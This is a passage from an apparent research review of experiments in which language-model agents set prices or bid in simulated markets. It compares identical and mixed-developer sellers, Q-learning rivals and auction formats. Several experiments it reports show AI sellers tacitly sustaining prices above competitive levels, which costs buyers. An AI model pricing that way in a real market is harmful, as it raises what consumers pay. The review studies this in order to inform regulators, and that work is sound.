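Keppo and colleagues think this confirms that poor monitoring undermines collusion. But the seller with less data could easily have noticed a price cut from its own sales. If both sellers charge 1.925 and one cuts to 1.473, the other's sales fall from 36.5 to 12.8. By the formula, sellers this patient should have been able to sustain collusion even with very unreliable detection. A simpler explanation is that a seller with no rival prices to look at made a cautious first guess and kept to it. The average price varied very little between runs (a standard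 deviation of 0.007), as one would expect if the first guess was about the same in nearly every run.

The experiment also lacks a pair in which neither seller sees the other's prices, so it cannot separate the effect of having less data from the effect of having unequal data. Bichler and colleagues ran such a pair in the same market with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When they hid the rival's price from both sellers, the average price index fell from 0.97 to 0.56, although it ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93 across the five runs. Summarizing the price history instead of listing every round lowered the index to 0.53, and combining the two changes lowered it to 0.31. Less information can therefore lower prices even when both sellers have the same amount.

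### The same differences with GPT-5-mini

Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, the model whose prices fell almost to cost when they told it not to collude.

| Pair | Average price | Above the competitive price | Profit per seller at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 2.312 | 57% | 23.9 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.999 | 36% | 33.3 |
| Full data and own data only | 2.087 | 42% | 31.8 |

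Both unequal pairs charged less than the identical pair but more than the joint-monopoly price of 1.925. The difference in patience cut the excess over the competitive price by 37%, compared with 55% for DeepSeek, and the difference in data cut it by 27%, compared with 69% for DeepSeek.

Profits, however, are higher when the sellers differ in patience. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers price above the level that a cartel would choose. Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one brings the price down to nearly that level and raises the profit index from about 0.14 to about 0.96. Buyers therefore pay less, even though the sellers' profits are much closer to a cartel's.

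The GPT-5-mini pair with unequal patience also charged far more than its baseline. The mixed pair charged 1.999, while the two identical pairs averaged 1.679, including 1.046 for the short-sighted pair. The same comparison with DeepSeek showed almost no effect. Neither result supports the idea that a difference in patience lowers prices beyond the effect of the short-sighted seller's own behavior.

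### A larger and a smaller version of one model

Only one pair in the study has sellers that run on different language models, one with 32 billion parameters and the other with 14 billion. These sellers charged 1.775 on average, barely less than two copies of the larger model did, but took more than twice as long to converge.

Keppo and colleagues attribute both results to a division of roles. In their account, the larger model leads by providing a steady reference point, and convergence is slow because the smaller model takes time to find it. In the run they describe, the larger model changed its price only 48 times in the first 344 rounds, to an average of 1.82, and wrote about avoiding price wars 97 times. The smaller model experimented more, with 83 price changes and an average of 1.89. By about round 250, the smaller model kept to prices between 1.80 and 1.85, and the larger model moved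 to 1.75.

The profits make the roles less clear. The larger model charges 1.75 and earns 34.3 per round, while the smaller one charges 1.80 and earns 30.0. The larger model, the supposed leader, therefore earns more than its follower, unlike a leader in d'Aspremont and colleagues' theory. The smaller model also does more to keep the price high, since it charges more. Both descriptions come from a single run.

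This pair is weak evidence against the view that high prices require identical sellers. The two models belong to the same family, and DeepSeek trained both to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so they may share the tendencies that matter for pricing, as Cao and Hu warn. Keppo and colleagues also didn't run two copies of the smaller model, so the pair has no baseline.

Because convergence was slow, these runs lasted 458 rounds on average, well beyond the 300 of the original experiment, and prices were still two thirds of the way to the joint-monopoly level. For this model family, at least, high prices are not just a result of stopping the experiment too early.

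### A language model against a Q-learning program

Keppo and colleagues tested the most extreme difference, between a language model and a Q-learning program. They trained two Q-learning programs against each other until their preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds, then put one of them in a market with a language model. The program kept its learned rule in the "frozen" condition and went on learning in the "adaptive" condition.

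The prices did not converge in any of the 20 runs. The language model typically held its price steady, with the stated aim of encouraging stability, while the program jumped between prices. In the frozen condition, for example, the language model held 1.59 for a while, then lowered its price to match the program's 1.51. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the program cannot interpret the language model's signals, and suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithms.

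But a trained Q-learning program may do just as badly with another Q-learning program. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, they reached a price index of only 0.13, not far from the 0.07 in the frozen condition. The low prices may therefore come from separating the program from its training partner, whatever kind of seller replaces it. Pairing two Q-learning programs that had not trained together would have tested this.

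The programs also had little chance to learn. They chose a random price with probability $e^{-0.004t}$ in round $t$, or about 250 times over the whole training. With the standard 15 prices and a memory of the last price pair, a program has to estimate 15 × 225 = 3,375 values, one for each price it could choose after each possible pair. Random exploration would never have reached most of these combinations.

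Bichler and colleagues did an independent check with Gemini 3 Flash and learning algorithms other than Q-learning, making two to six runs of 300 rounds per pair.

| Gemini 3 Flash's rival | Gemini's price index | Rival's price index |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| A fixed rule that undercuts Gemini's last price by one step | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Bandit regret matching, which learns only from its own profits | 0.57 | 0.53 |
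| PPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Full-information regret matching, which also works out what other prices would have earned | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Prices were lower when Gemini competed against any of the learning algorithms than against a second copy of itself, which supports the finding of Keppo and colleagues. But prices stayed near the joint-monopoly level with the undercutting rule, even though it is no better than Q-learning at interpreting a language model's signals. Gemini can keep charging a high price against a rival that follows one step below, because the rival never cuts further. Whether a different kind of algorithm lowers prices therefore depends on how it responds to a high price.

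### More than two identical sellers

Keppo and colleagues also added more patient copies of the 32-billion-parameter model. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, and conclude that more competitors break up collusion. Convergence took 208 rounds with three sellers and 542 with four, and never happened with five.

These percentages all use 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the benchmarks change with the number of sellers. The table corrects for this by using Lee's benchmarks for four sellers and applying the same conditions for three and five.

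| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Joint-monopoly price | Above the competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged exactly the joint-monopoly price of 2.00. This may be partly coincidence, because 2.00 is also a round number and twice the unit cost. Prices fell with a fourth and a fifth seller, but five sellers still charged 15% more than the competitive price. The 15% is a low estimate, because these runs never converged and it is based on the lowest of the five prices in the final round.

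Convergence takes longer with five sellers than with two partly because more pairs of prices have to stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Two sellers form one pair and five form ten, and a single seller that tries a new price can restart the count.

Other models keep prices high with more sellers. In Lee's four-seller market, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a profit index of 0.79 and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.72, each over 20 runs. Four DeepSeek sellers charging 1.632 would have an index of about 0.57. Bichler and colleagues ran three and four copies of Gemini 3 Flash in their market with identical products, where the incentive to undercut is strongest. With three sellers, the price kept falling toward cost and jumping back up. With four, all of them charged the highest allowed price from round 74 onward. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference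 may be due to chance, but the fourth seller clearly didn't rule out a high price.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports a similar result for five firms run by GPT-4, which chose how much to produce and invest instead of setting prices. In all three runs of 300 rounds, the four largest firms kept the price up by producing less than the competitive quantity, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more. Every firm earned at least its competitive profit. Unequal market shares were enough to give copies of the same model different roles.

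## Markets with models from different developers

Models from different developers differ in training data, fine-tuning and behavior, so mixing them is a much stricter test of whether high prices require similar sellers than mixing two sizes of one model. The main evidence comes from Lee, who put models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in the same simulated market.

### Four developers in one market

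Lee used the cheapest model that each of four developers offered in September 2026 and set it to reason as little as possible. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, or Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek for short.

All sellers received a trimmed version of P1, the prefix that led to the higher prices with GPT-4. Its stated goal is the highest cumulative profit over the long run, and it gives the unit cost, the number of firms and the allowed price range (0 to 5). It doesn't mention undercutting. In each round, each seller also received all prices from the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the plan and insight it had written the round before, each up to 40 words long.

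The market has four sellers so that all four models can compete in it. With the standard demand formula, the competitive price is 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price is 2.05. Per 100 potential buyers, each seller earns 8.2 at the competitive price and 20.1 at the joint-monopoly price. Sellers have an incentive to undercut the joint-monopoly price, because a seller that alone drops from 2.05 to 1.50 earns 34 and leaves each rival with about 8.

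Lee tested 11 market compositions. Four had one model running all the sellers, six had two models running two sellers each, and one had each of the four models running one seller. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the results come from the last 50 rounds. The table shows the single-model markets.

| Model running all four sellers | Profit index | Average price | Price index | Runs near monopoly profit | Overpriced runs |
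|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.80 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 1.33 | 16 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT | -0.15 | 2.62 | 1.78 | 4 | 14 |

A run counts as earning near-monopoly profit if its profit index is at least 0.6, and as overpriced if its average price is more than 0.30 above the joint-monopoly price.

Claude sellers usually settled on one price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 15 rounds and stayed there. Most Gemini markets also settled early, but some stayed at prices that were far too high. Lee describes all four overpriced runs as stuck at 3.00, where each seller earns less than half of its competitive profit. That can't be right for all four, because Lee also reports that 18 of the 20 Gemini runs earned well above the competitive profit. Half of the DeepSeek markets settled between 1.21 and 1.43 after a series of one-cent cuts, and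 the rest settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

GPT has the lowest profit index and the highest prices. In 14 runs its sellers' prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. Buyers paid more than a cartel would have charged, so the low profit index does not mean that this market was the most competitive.

The gap between Claude and Gemini on one side and DeepSeek and GPT on the other is too large to be due to chance. All the sellers had the same prompt and market, so the gap is evidence that their behavior reflects traits that differ between models rather than a tendency all language models share.

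### How mixing changes profits and prices

Lee measures the effect of mixing as the gap between a mixed market's profit index and its baseline. Four Gemini sellers reach a profit index of 0.72 and four DeepSeek sellers reach 0.24, so the baseline for a market with two of each is 0.48. The mixed market reached 0.73, which gives a mixing effect of

$$0.73 - \frac{0.72 + 0.24}{2} = +0.25$$

Lee tested how easily chance could produce an effect this large by pooling the 20 mixed runs with the 40 single-model runs, shuffling the labels 20,000 times and recalculating the effect each time. About 5% of the shuffles gave an effect at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.049).

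The table gives Lee's profit results for all seven mixed markets. The last two columns show the same comparison for average prices, which Lee reports but does not compare this way.

| Models | Profit index: baseline | Profit index: mixed market | Mixing effect | p | Price: baseline | Price: mixed market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | +0.16 | 0.035 | 2.10 | 2.08 |
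| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | +0.25 | 0.049 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | +0.06 | 0.740 | 2.46 | 2.06 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | -0.19 | 0.131 | 1.71 | 1.56 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | -0.04 | -0.36 | 0.091 | 2.27 | 1.55 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | -0.11 | -0.15 | 0.437 | 2.07 | 1.55 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | -0.38 | 0.017 | 2.08 | 1.41 |

Lee concludes that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion. In Lee's interpretation, the outcome depends on which models take part, and a mixed market that includes Gemini becomes more collusive than the identical-model markets of its component models.

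The statistical evidence for the individual effects is weak. Running seven tests at the 5% level gives about a 30% chance of at least one false positive. After a standard correction for this, none of the six two-model effects is significant. The effect for all four models remains significant under one of Lee's two tests (p = 0.049) but not under the other (p = 0.117).

Lee collected the data in two batches of ten runs on consecutive days. The effect for Gemini and GPT was -0.30 in the first batch and +0.43 in the second, so Lee does not interpret it. The effect for all four models was nearly the same in both batches (-0.39 and -0.37).

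Average prices were lower in every mixed market than in its baseline, although the difference was negligible for Gemini and Claude. Mixing Gemini with DeepSeek raised profits by a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, even though buyers paid slightly less than the baseline price.

This is possible because profit is low at both ends of the price range. If all four sellers charged 1.90, the baseline price for Gemini and DeepSeek, their profit index would be 0.93. The baseline profit index is only 0.48 because it averages Gemini markets, where prices were sometimes far too high, with DeepSeek markets, where many prices were near the competitive level. Mixing two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers helped mainly because their prices tended to fall between these extremes, where profits are highest.

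Lee's figures for consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, are consistent with the prices. Buyers did slightly worse than in the baseline in the market that combined Gemini and Claude, and better in the other six mixed markets. The Gemini and Claude market was about as bad for buyers as a cartel.

Mixing developers showed no sign of raising prices in this experiment. It may have lowered them, but that is less certain. Much of the fall in the markets with GPT occurred because GPT's prices no longer drifted to 3.00, and without those markets the differences shrink to 0.02, 0.08 and 0.15. Lee ran no significance test on prices.

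### Sellers without a copy in the market

A market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers is only partly mixed, since every seller still has one copy of itself among its rivals. The market with all four models is the only one where no seller has a copy. If competing against copies helps sellers keep prices up, prices should fall as the number of copies falls.

Lee's design allows a fair comparison of the single-model markets, the two-model markets and the four-model market, because each model runs a quarter of all the sellers in each group. The next table sorts Lee's runs into these three groups.

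| | One model | Two models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself each seller faces | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs | 80 | 120 | 20 |
| Average price | 2.08 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| Average profit index | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Near monopoly profit | 53% | 45% | 15% |
| Partly collusive | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Near competitive profit | 13% | 22% | 50% |
| Overpriced | 23% | 9% | 0% |
| Below cost | 3% | 4% | 0% |

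The average price falls at each step and ends slightly above the competitive price of 1.33. Part of the fall comes from fewer overpriced runs, but runs near monopoly profit also become rarer and runs near competitive profit become more common. This is the best evidence so far that prices stay higher when sellers use the same model.

Another possible explanation is that the model most willing to undercut leads the other sellers to lower their prices. A market with four different models always contains that model, whereas three of the four single-model markets don't. Prices would then fall with diversity even if no seller gained anything from facing a copy of itself. DeepSeek is the obvious candidate, since its single-model markets had the lowest prices. Prices were lower in the four-model market than in the market with four DeepSeek sellers (1.41 against 1.51), which this explanation alone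 would not predict, but with 20 runs of each, the difference may be chance.

Lee did not run markets in which three sellers used one model and the fourth used another, which would help to separate the explanations. If a single DeepSeek seller among three Claude sellers brought prices down as far as three different rivals did, undercutting by that one seller would explain the drop.

Only five of the 20 runs with four-model markets had settled by the end. The markets' average profit index was 0.15 over the last 100 rounds but 0.02 over the last 50, so it must have been about 0.28 in rounds 101 to 150. Profits might have fallen further or recovered in longer runs.

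### High openings and early freezing

Lee attributes the price levels to how each model behaves in the first 30 rounds. The table pools all markets in which a model took part. A new undercut is a round in which a rival's price drops at least one cent below the seller's for the first time.

| Model | Average opening price | Rounds with a price change, rounds 2–30 | Rounds with a price change, rounds 31–200 | Cuts its price after a new undercut, rounds 2–30 | Cuts its price after a new undercut, rounds 31–200 |
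|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 50% | 8% | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 27% | 3% | 54% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 77% | 27% | 63% | 31% |
| GPT | 1.87 | 40% | 23% | 23% | 30% |

All 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50. Both prices are above the joint-monopoly level, so prices in a market with either model usually fall at first, with sellers following each other down. After about 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude almost stop changing their prices and usually don't respond when a rival undercuts them, so the market stays near whatever prices it has reached by then.

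Lee calls Gemini an anchor because it sets the highest opening price and settles at the highest final price, which leaves the other sellers in its markets at a high price too. Claude opens lower, and in a market with DeepSeek it follows DeepSeek's price cuts before it stops changing its price.

DeepSeek opens higher than Claude on average, yet four DeepSeek sellers end up 0.40 below four Claude sellers, so the opening price can't fully explain where prices end up. How soon the sellers stop cutting prices seems to matter at least as much.

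The opening prices may also depend heavily on the prompt. Claude's 2.50 is the midpoint of the allowed range of 0 to 5. In Lee and Park's experiment, where the range was 0 to 4, a larger Claude model settled close to the midpoint of 2.00. If Claude starts in the middle, a prompt with an upper limit of 3 would make it open at 1.50, and its markets might look competitive. Changing the limit would be an easy way to test this, but Lee kept it fixed.

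This behavior gives little support to the price-war explanation of high prices. A seller that ignores about four in five new undercuts gives its rivals little reason to fear retaliation. The models that write most about price wars also don't charge the most. The term appears in 53% of DeepSeek's notes and only 4% of Claude's. However, the undercuts Lee observed arose naturally and were often small, and a seller that ignores a two-cent cut might still respond to a large one. Forcing a large cut, as Tran and Yu did with GPT-5.2, would show whether these models ever retaliate.

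The rivals don't take full advantage of this passivity either. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini's price averaged 1.85 and DeepSeek's averaged 1.79. At those prices, a DeepSeek seller could have increased its single-round profit by about 30% by dropping to 1.51, but it stayed six cents below Gemini. Prices were high partly because Gemini didn't respond to cuts and partly because DeepSeek didn't try a bigger one, which is close to the exploration objection to Q-learning experiments.

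### Why markets with GPT do not settle

Lee counts a run as settled if at most five of the last 50 rounds contain a price change of more than half a cent by any seller. By this measure, 102 of the 120 runs without GPT settled, compared with 11 of the 100 runs with it. When all the sellers were Gemini, 19 of 20 runs settled, but only one of 20 did when GPT ran half the sellers.

Sellers running different models can reach a stable price. Gemini and Claude did so in all 20 of their shared runs. Overall, markets that paired two of the three models other than GPT reached one as often as single-model markets of those three.

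The GPT sellers' notes suggest why these sellers behave differently. The notes contain a rule to stay near the rivals' prices and adjust when the gap gets too big, but no calculation of profit. When all four sellers follow this rule, it doesn't set any particular price level, and prices follow the last seller to move. That fits both the runs that drifted to 3.00 and the two that fell below cost.

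GPT's own price changes are enough to explain why its markets with Gemini and Claude fail the test. After round 30, a GPT seller changes its price in 23% of rounds. If two GPT sellers did so independently, about 20 of the last 50 rounds would contain a change even if the other two sellers never changed their prices. The average was 16 in markets with Gemini and 19 in markets with Claude. Lee thinks the other sellers also treat GPT's changes as signals and respond, so that the price changes never end, but the counts can be explained without this. Gemini and Claude may have changed their prices almost as rarely as usual.

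### Who earns the profit

The seller that keeps the price high rarely gains the most from it. The table shows how each model did in the two-model markets.

| Models | Average prices | Profit indices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 2.09 and 2.07 | 0.88 and 0.95 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.85 and 1.79 | 0.59 and 0.87 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.59 and 1.53 | 0.27 and 0.39 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.05 and 2.07 | 0.52 and 0.17 |
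| Claude and GPT | 1.50 and 1.60 | 0.25 and -0.32 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.47 and 1.63 | 0.26 and -0.48 |

DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. All six pairwise differences are statistically significant, although Gemini and Claude tied in 14 of their 20 runs.

Among the three models other than GPT, the cheaper seller always earns more. Lee points out that this follows from the demand formula, because a seller a few cents below its rivals takes some of their customers and loses little on each sale. The gap between sellers lasts because Gemini and Claude seldom respond to an undercut once they have settled on a price, as the table of price changes shows. The result resembles the split in d'Aspremont and colleagues' theory of price leadership.

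DeepSeek sellers earn much more when some of their rivals are Gemini sellers. Per 100 potential buyers, a DeepSeek seller earns about 11.0 when all its rivals are copies and 18.6 when two of them are Gemini sellers. A Gemini seller's profit falls from 16.8 to 15.2 in the same market, which is still nearly twice the competitive profit. Lee concludes that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up will find the one that gained least, and that the firm that gained most may never have raised its price.

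GPT loses to every partner because it times its price changes badly. Its average price is almost the same as Gemini's when they share a market, but it tends to charge more than a partner that has just cut its price and less than one that has just raised it.

In the market with all four models, Claude had the highest profit index (0.16), followed by DeepSeek (0.12), Gemini (0.09) and GPT (-0.29). This order differs slightly from the previous one, although Lee states that they are the same. The differences among the top three are small, so the safer conclusion is that GPT does worst and Gemini earns less than the models that price just below it.

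Two sellers using the same model can also split profits unequally. Bichler and colleagues ran both sellers on Gemini 3 Flash in their market with identical products, where the cheapest seller takes every buyer. One seller received the full price history and set a price each round. The other received a summary and returned a set of probabilities from which the software drew its price. Over the last 100 rounds, the seller with the full history always charged the highest allowed price. Its rival charged the same price in two thirds of the rounds and one step less in the rest, earning 66% of the total profit.

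The paper calls this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". Which seller harvests can depend on the model. In one setup, both sellers named a price and differed only in whether they saw a full or a summarized history. With Gemini 3 Flash, the seller with the summary earned 86% of the profit. With GPT-5.6 Terra at a medium reasoning setting, the seller with the full history earned 96%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results show that such splits happen but not how often.

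Bichler and colleagues also found low prices in three-seller markets where some sellers named a price and others returned probabilities. When all three sellers named a price, prices stayed well above the competitive level. The first result resembles the low prices in Lee's four-model market, but it again comes from one run per market.

### How far these results reach

Lee's experiment is better evidence about four particular models under one prompt than about mixing in general. In Lee and Park's market, a one-sentence reminder that a lower price may attract customers pushed Claude Haiku 4.5's profit below the competitive level. If the same sentence had that effect in Lee's market, Claude would no longer count as collusive, and every baseline that includes it would change.

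Lee used the cheapest models with minimal reasoning, so GPT-5 nano's failure to settle is weak evidence about larger OpenAI models such as GPT-5.2, which matches price cuts in full when future profit counts. Lee also reports no test with a single seller, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 nano could find a profitable price even without rivals. If it couldn't, the markets with GPT show what happens when a firm uses an incompetent pricing program, and the three two-model markets without GPT are more informative.

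Providers can also change a model without changing its name, and Lee can't rule out that one did so between the two batches. DeepSeek's profit index in its own market was 0.04 in the first batch and 0.43 in the second. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096), but DeepSeek's result is used in four of the seven baselines.

Finally, Lee's two-model markets have four sellers, so some of them use the same model. A mixed pair in a two-seller market contains no copies, so Lee's markets are not a direct substitute for it. A seller with only one rival can also more easily see who cut the price and respond to that seller alone.

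### Two-seller markets with different developers

No published experiment appears to pair two price-setting sellers whose models come from different developers. Fish and colleagues varied only the prompt between their sellers, and Keppo and colleagues paired two sizes of one model family. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) mixed sellers using OpenAI and Anthropic models, but in an auction. The closest two-firm evidence comes from a market in which firms choose quantities and their output determines the price.

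Lin, Ojha and colleagues designed this market in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Two firms each decide how much to make of two products. If the firms together make $Q$ units of a product, it sells for $100 - Q/2$. In the main version, one firm makes the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. Under competition, each firm would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The language models tended to divide the market instead, each leaving one product almost entirely to its rival.

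Lin and colleagues paired only identical models, so that they could attribute the results to the model rather than to a mismatch between two. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, added pairs of models from different developers. They mainly studied ways to prevent collusion, but they also ran each pair 15 times without any rules against it.

Each run receives a score from 0 to 4 for how much more the firms specialize, and how much more one firm dominates each product, than under competition. A score of 0 means no increase, and 4 means severe market division.

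| Pair | Average grade | Average of the two identical pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | | |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | | |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | | |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 2.87 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.00 | +0.13 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.07 | -0.13 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that using different developers does not reliably disrupt collusion, and that identical models do not collude more strongly. The figures support this, with mixed pairs scoring 3.22 on average and identical pairs 2.98. With 45 runs on each side and grades that vary by about one point between runs, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The identical pairs would also be expected to have the higher average if identical models colluded more strongly.

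However, the grades measure market division, not prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that firms in Lin and colleagues' runs often settled at around 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That counts as severe division, but buyers would be better off than under competition, because with 85 units of each product on sale the price is 57.5 rather than 63.3. Profits in the new runs on average exceeded the competitive benchmark, which suggests that the firms did not usually overproduce this much. But the profit figures pool all six pairs, so they can't show whether the mixed pairs kept prices as high as the identical ones.

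Dividing this market is also easier than agreeing on a price. Each firm has one product that it makes more cheaply, and specializing in it is an obvious choice for any competent model, whoever trained it, so the two firms don't need to think alike. Two sellers in the standard pricing market have no similarly obvious choice among the 45 prices between the competitive and joint-monopoly levels, so copies of the same model should have an advantage there.

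## Auction experiments with identical and mixed bidders

Language models can also bid in auctions. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays its own bid, so bidders that avoid competing keep their bids low and the seller earns less. A low bid corresponds to a high price in the pricing experiments.

### Two bidders who value the item equally

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 in an auction that Banchio and Skrzypacz had used for Q-learning programs in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022). In each round, two bidders compete for one item that both value at $v$. The winner earns $v$ minus its bid, and ties are broken at random.

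Suppose $v$ is 1 and both bid 0.60. Each wins half the time and earns 0.20 per round on average. A bidder that raises its bid to 0.61 wins every time and earns 0.39. Its rival then does best by bidding 0.62, and the bids keep rising until both are about 1. At that point neither earns anything, but neither can do better by changing its bid, so the competitive bid is $v$.

GPT-4 effectively bids in whole cents, and Fish and colleagues note that this adds equilibria just below $v$. If both bidders bid one cent below $v$, each earns half a cent on average, and a bidder that raised its bid to $v$ would earn nothing. Both bidding two cents below $v$ is also an equilibrium, because a bidder that outbid its rival by a cent would earn one cent for certain, which is no better on average than earning two cents half the time. Bidders can therefore make a tiny profit even when they compete fully.

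Sustaining low bids takes more patience than sustaining moderately high prices. If both bidders bid $b$, one who outbids the other by a cent gains about $(v-b)/2$ once. If the rival then bids $v$ in every later round, the bidder who deviated loses the same amount each round. Low bids therefore last only if $\delta$ is at least 0.5, even if $b$ is only slightly below $v$. In the standard pricing market, a $\delta$ of about 0.17 is enough to sustain a price of 1.69, because a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers, while an extra cent wins the whole auction.

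### One clause in the prompt

Fish and colleagues ran this auction 24 times in March 2024, with 300 rounds per run and two copies of GPT-4 as the bidders. As in their pricing experiment, each bidder kept private notes and saw its results from the last 100 rounds. They used two prompts, A1 and A2, for 12 runs each. Both prompts make long-run profit the top priority and encourage exploration, and they differ in a single clause:

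| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| What to keep in mind | "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits (when you win)" | "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction" |
| Average profit per bidder | 0.115$v$ | 0.006$v$ |
| Profit index | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Average winning bid | 0.77$v$ | 0.99$v$ |

The last two rows are calculated from the profits. Two bidders that both bid zero would earn 0.5$v$ each, which corresponds to 1 on the profit index. The winning bid is $v$ minus the bidders' combined profits.

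Under A1, the seller lost almost a quarter of the item's value, and the bidders earned about 19 times as much as under A2. Bidding under A2 was practically competitive. The A2 bidders' profit was close to what the equilibria created by rounding allow, which is an average of up to about 0.005$v$ across the values of $v$ in the experiment.

This is a cleaner test of wording than the comparison of pricing prefixes P1 and P2, which differ in several phrases. In the auction, A2's single, accurate reminder nearly removed the effect. P2 has a similar reminder, that a lower price sells more, but GPT-4's prices under it were still almost halfway to the joint-monopoly level. Supracompetitive outcomes therefore look more like an artefact of the prompt when GPT-4 bids than when it sells.

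The auction itself probably explains part of the contrast, since low bids are harder to sustain. Fish and colleagues also ran no auctions without a reminder, so it is unclear whether A1 lowers GPT-4's bids, A2 raises them, or both.

### What Q-learning bidders add

Q-learning programs also bid low in this auction, but only when they received less information than GPT-4 did. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, with $v = 1$ and bids in steps of 0.05. The average bid ended at 0.24 when the programs were told only whether they had won, but bids rose to the competitive level when the programs were also told the lowest bid that would have won.

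Revealing the winning bid matters because, without it, a Q-learning program updates only its profit estimate for the bid it just made. After the programs have bid each other up, their old estimates for low bids are still high, so both gradually return to low bids. If they receive the winning bid, they can calculate that a low bid would have lost, and their estimate for it falls sharply.

GPT-4 received this information after every round and still bid low under A1, so its low bids must have another explanation. It may expect a higher bid to start a bidding war, or it may be following the reminder that low bids are profitable. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody has forced one of the bidders to raise its bid to see how the other responds.

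All 24 runs used identical bidders with identical prompts, so they provide no evidence about mixed pairs. The closest precedent in the same auction comes from simpler algorithms. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), Q-learning programs bid significantly higher against Exp3, another learning algorithm, than against each other. This supports the idea that similar bidders keep bids low more easily. However, the same paper shows that Q-learners' low bids against each other depend on the starting values of their estimates, and language models have no such values.

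Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, compared bids by 20 language models from 19 developers in a first-price auction without messages. After they controlled for the items' known features, bids from two deployments of one model were slightly correlated (0.053), while bids from different models were not (0.0001). The correlation between copies disappeared at a temperature of 1, the randomness setting that Fish and colleagues used for GPT-4. The correlation also does not measure whether the bids were low.

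### Double auctions

In a double auction, several buyers post bids and several sellers post asks, the prices they are willing to accept. A trade happens when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Many stock and commodity exchanges work this way. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues used this format to compare sellers that all ran on the same model with sellers that ran on a mix of models.

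The market has five buyers, who value each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers, whose cost is $80 per lot. Language models act for both the buyers and the sellers over 30 rounds. In each round, every trader can trade one lot, and the software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. The price is halfway between the matched bid and ask, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 lead to a trade at $93.

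Agrawal and colleagues take $90 as the competitive price and treat anything above it as supracompetitive. This benchmark is weak because at any price between $80 and $100, five buyers each want one lot and five sellers each want to sell one, so supply equals demand. The $90 price only splits the gains equally. Cahyono (2026) points out in *Sticky Collusion* that no seller gains by undercutting, because each can sell only one lot per round. A seller whose lot sells at $97 would earn less by asking $95. A price above $90 may therefore reflect hard bargaining with the buyers rather than restraint among the sellers.

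Agrawal and colleagues also measure coordination more directly, by having GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, score each seller's private reasoning in each round from 1 (little or no coordination) to 4 (a high level). The scores agreed almost perfectly when the model scored 500 rounds ten times each, but Agrawal and colleagues did not check them against human judgments.

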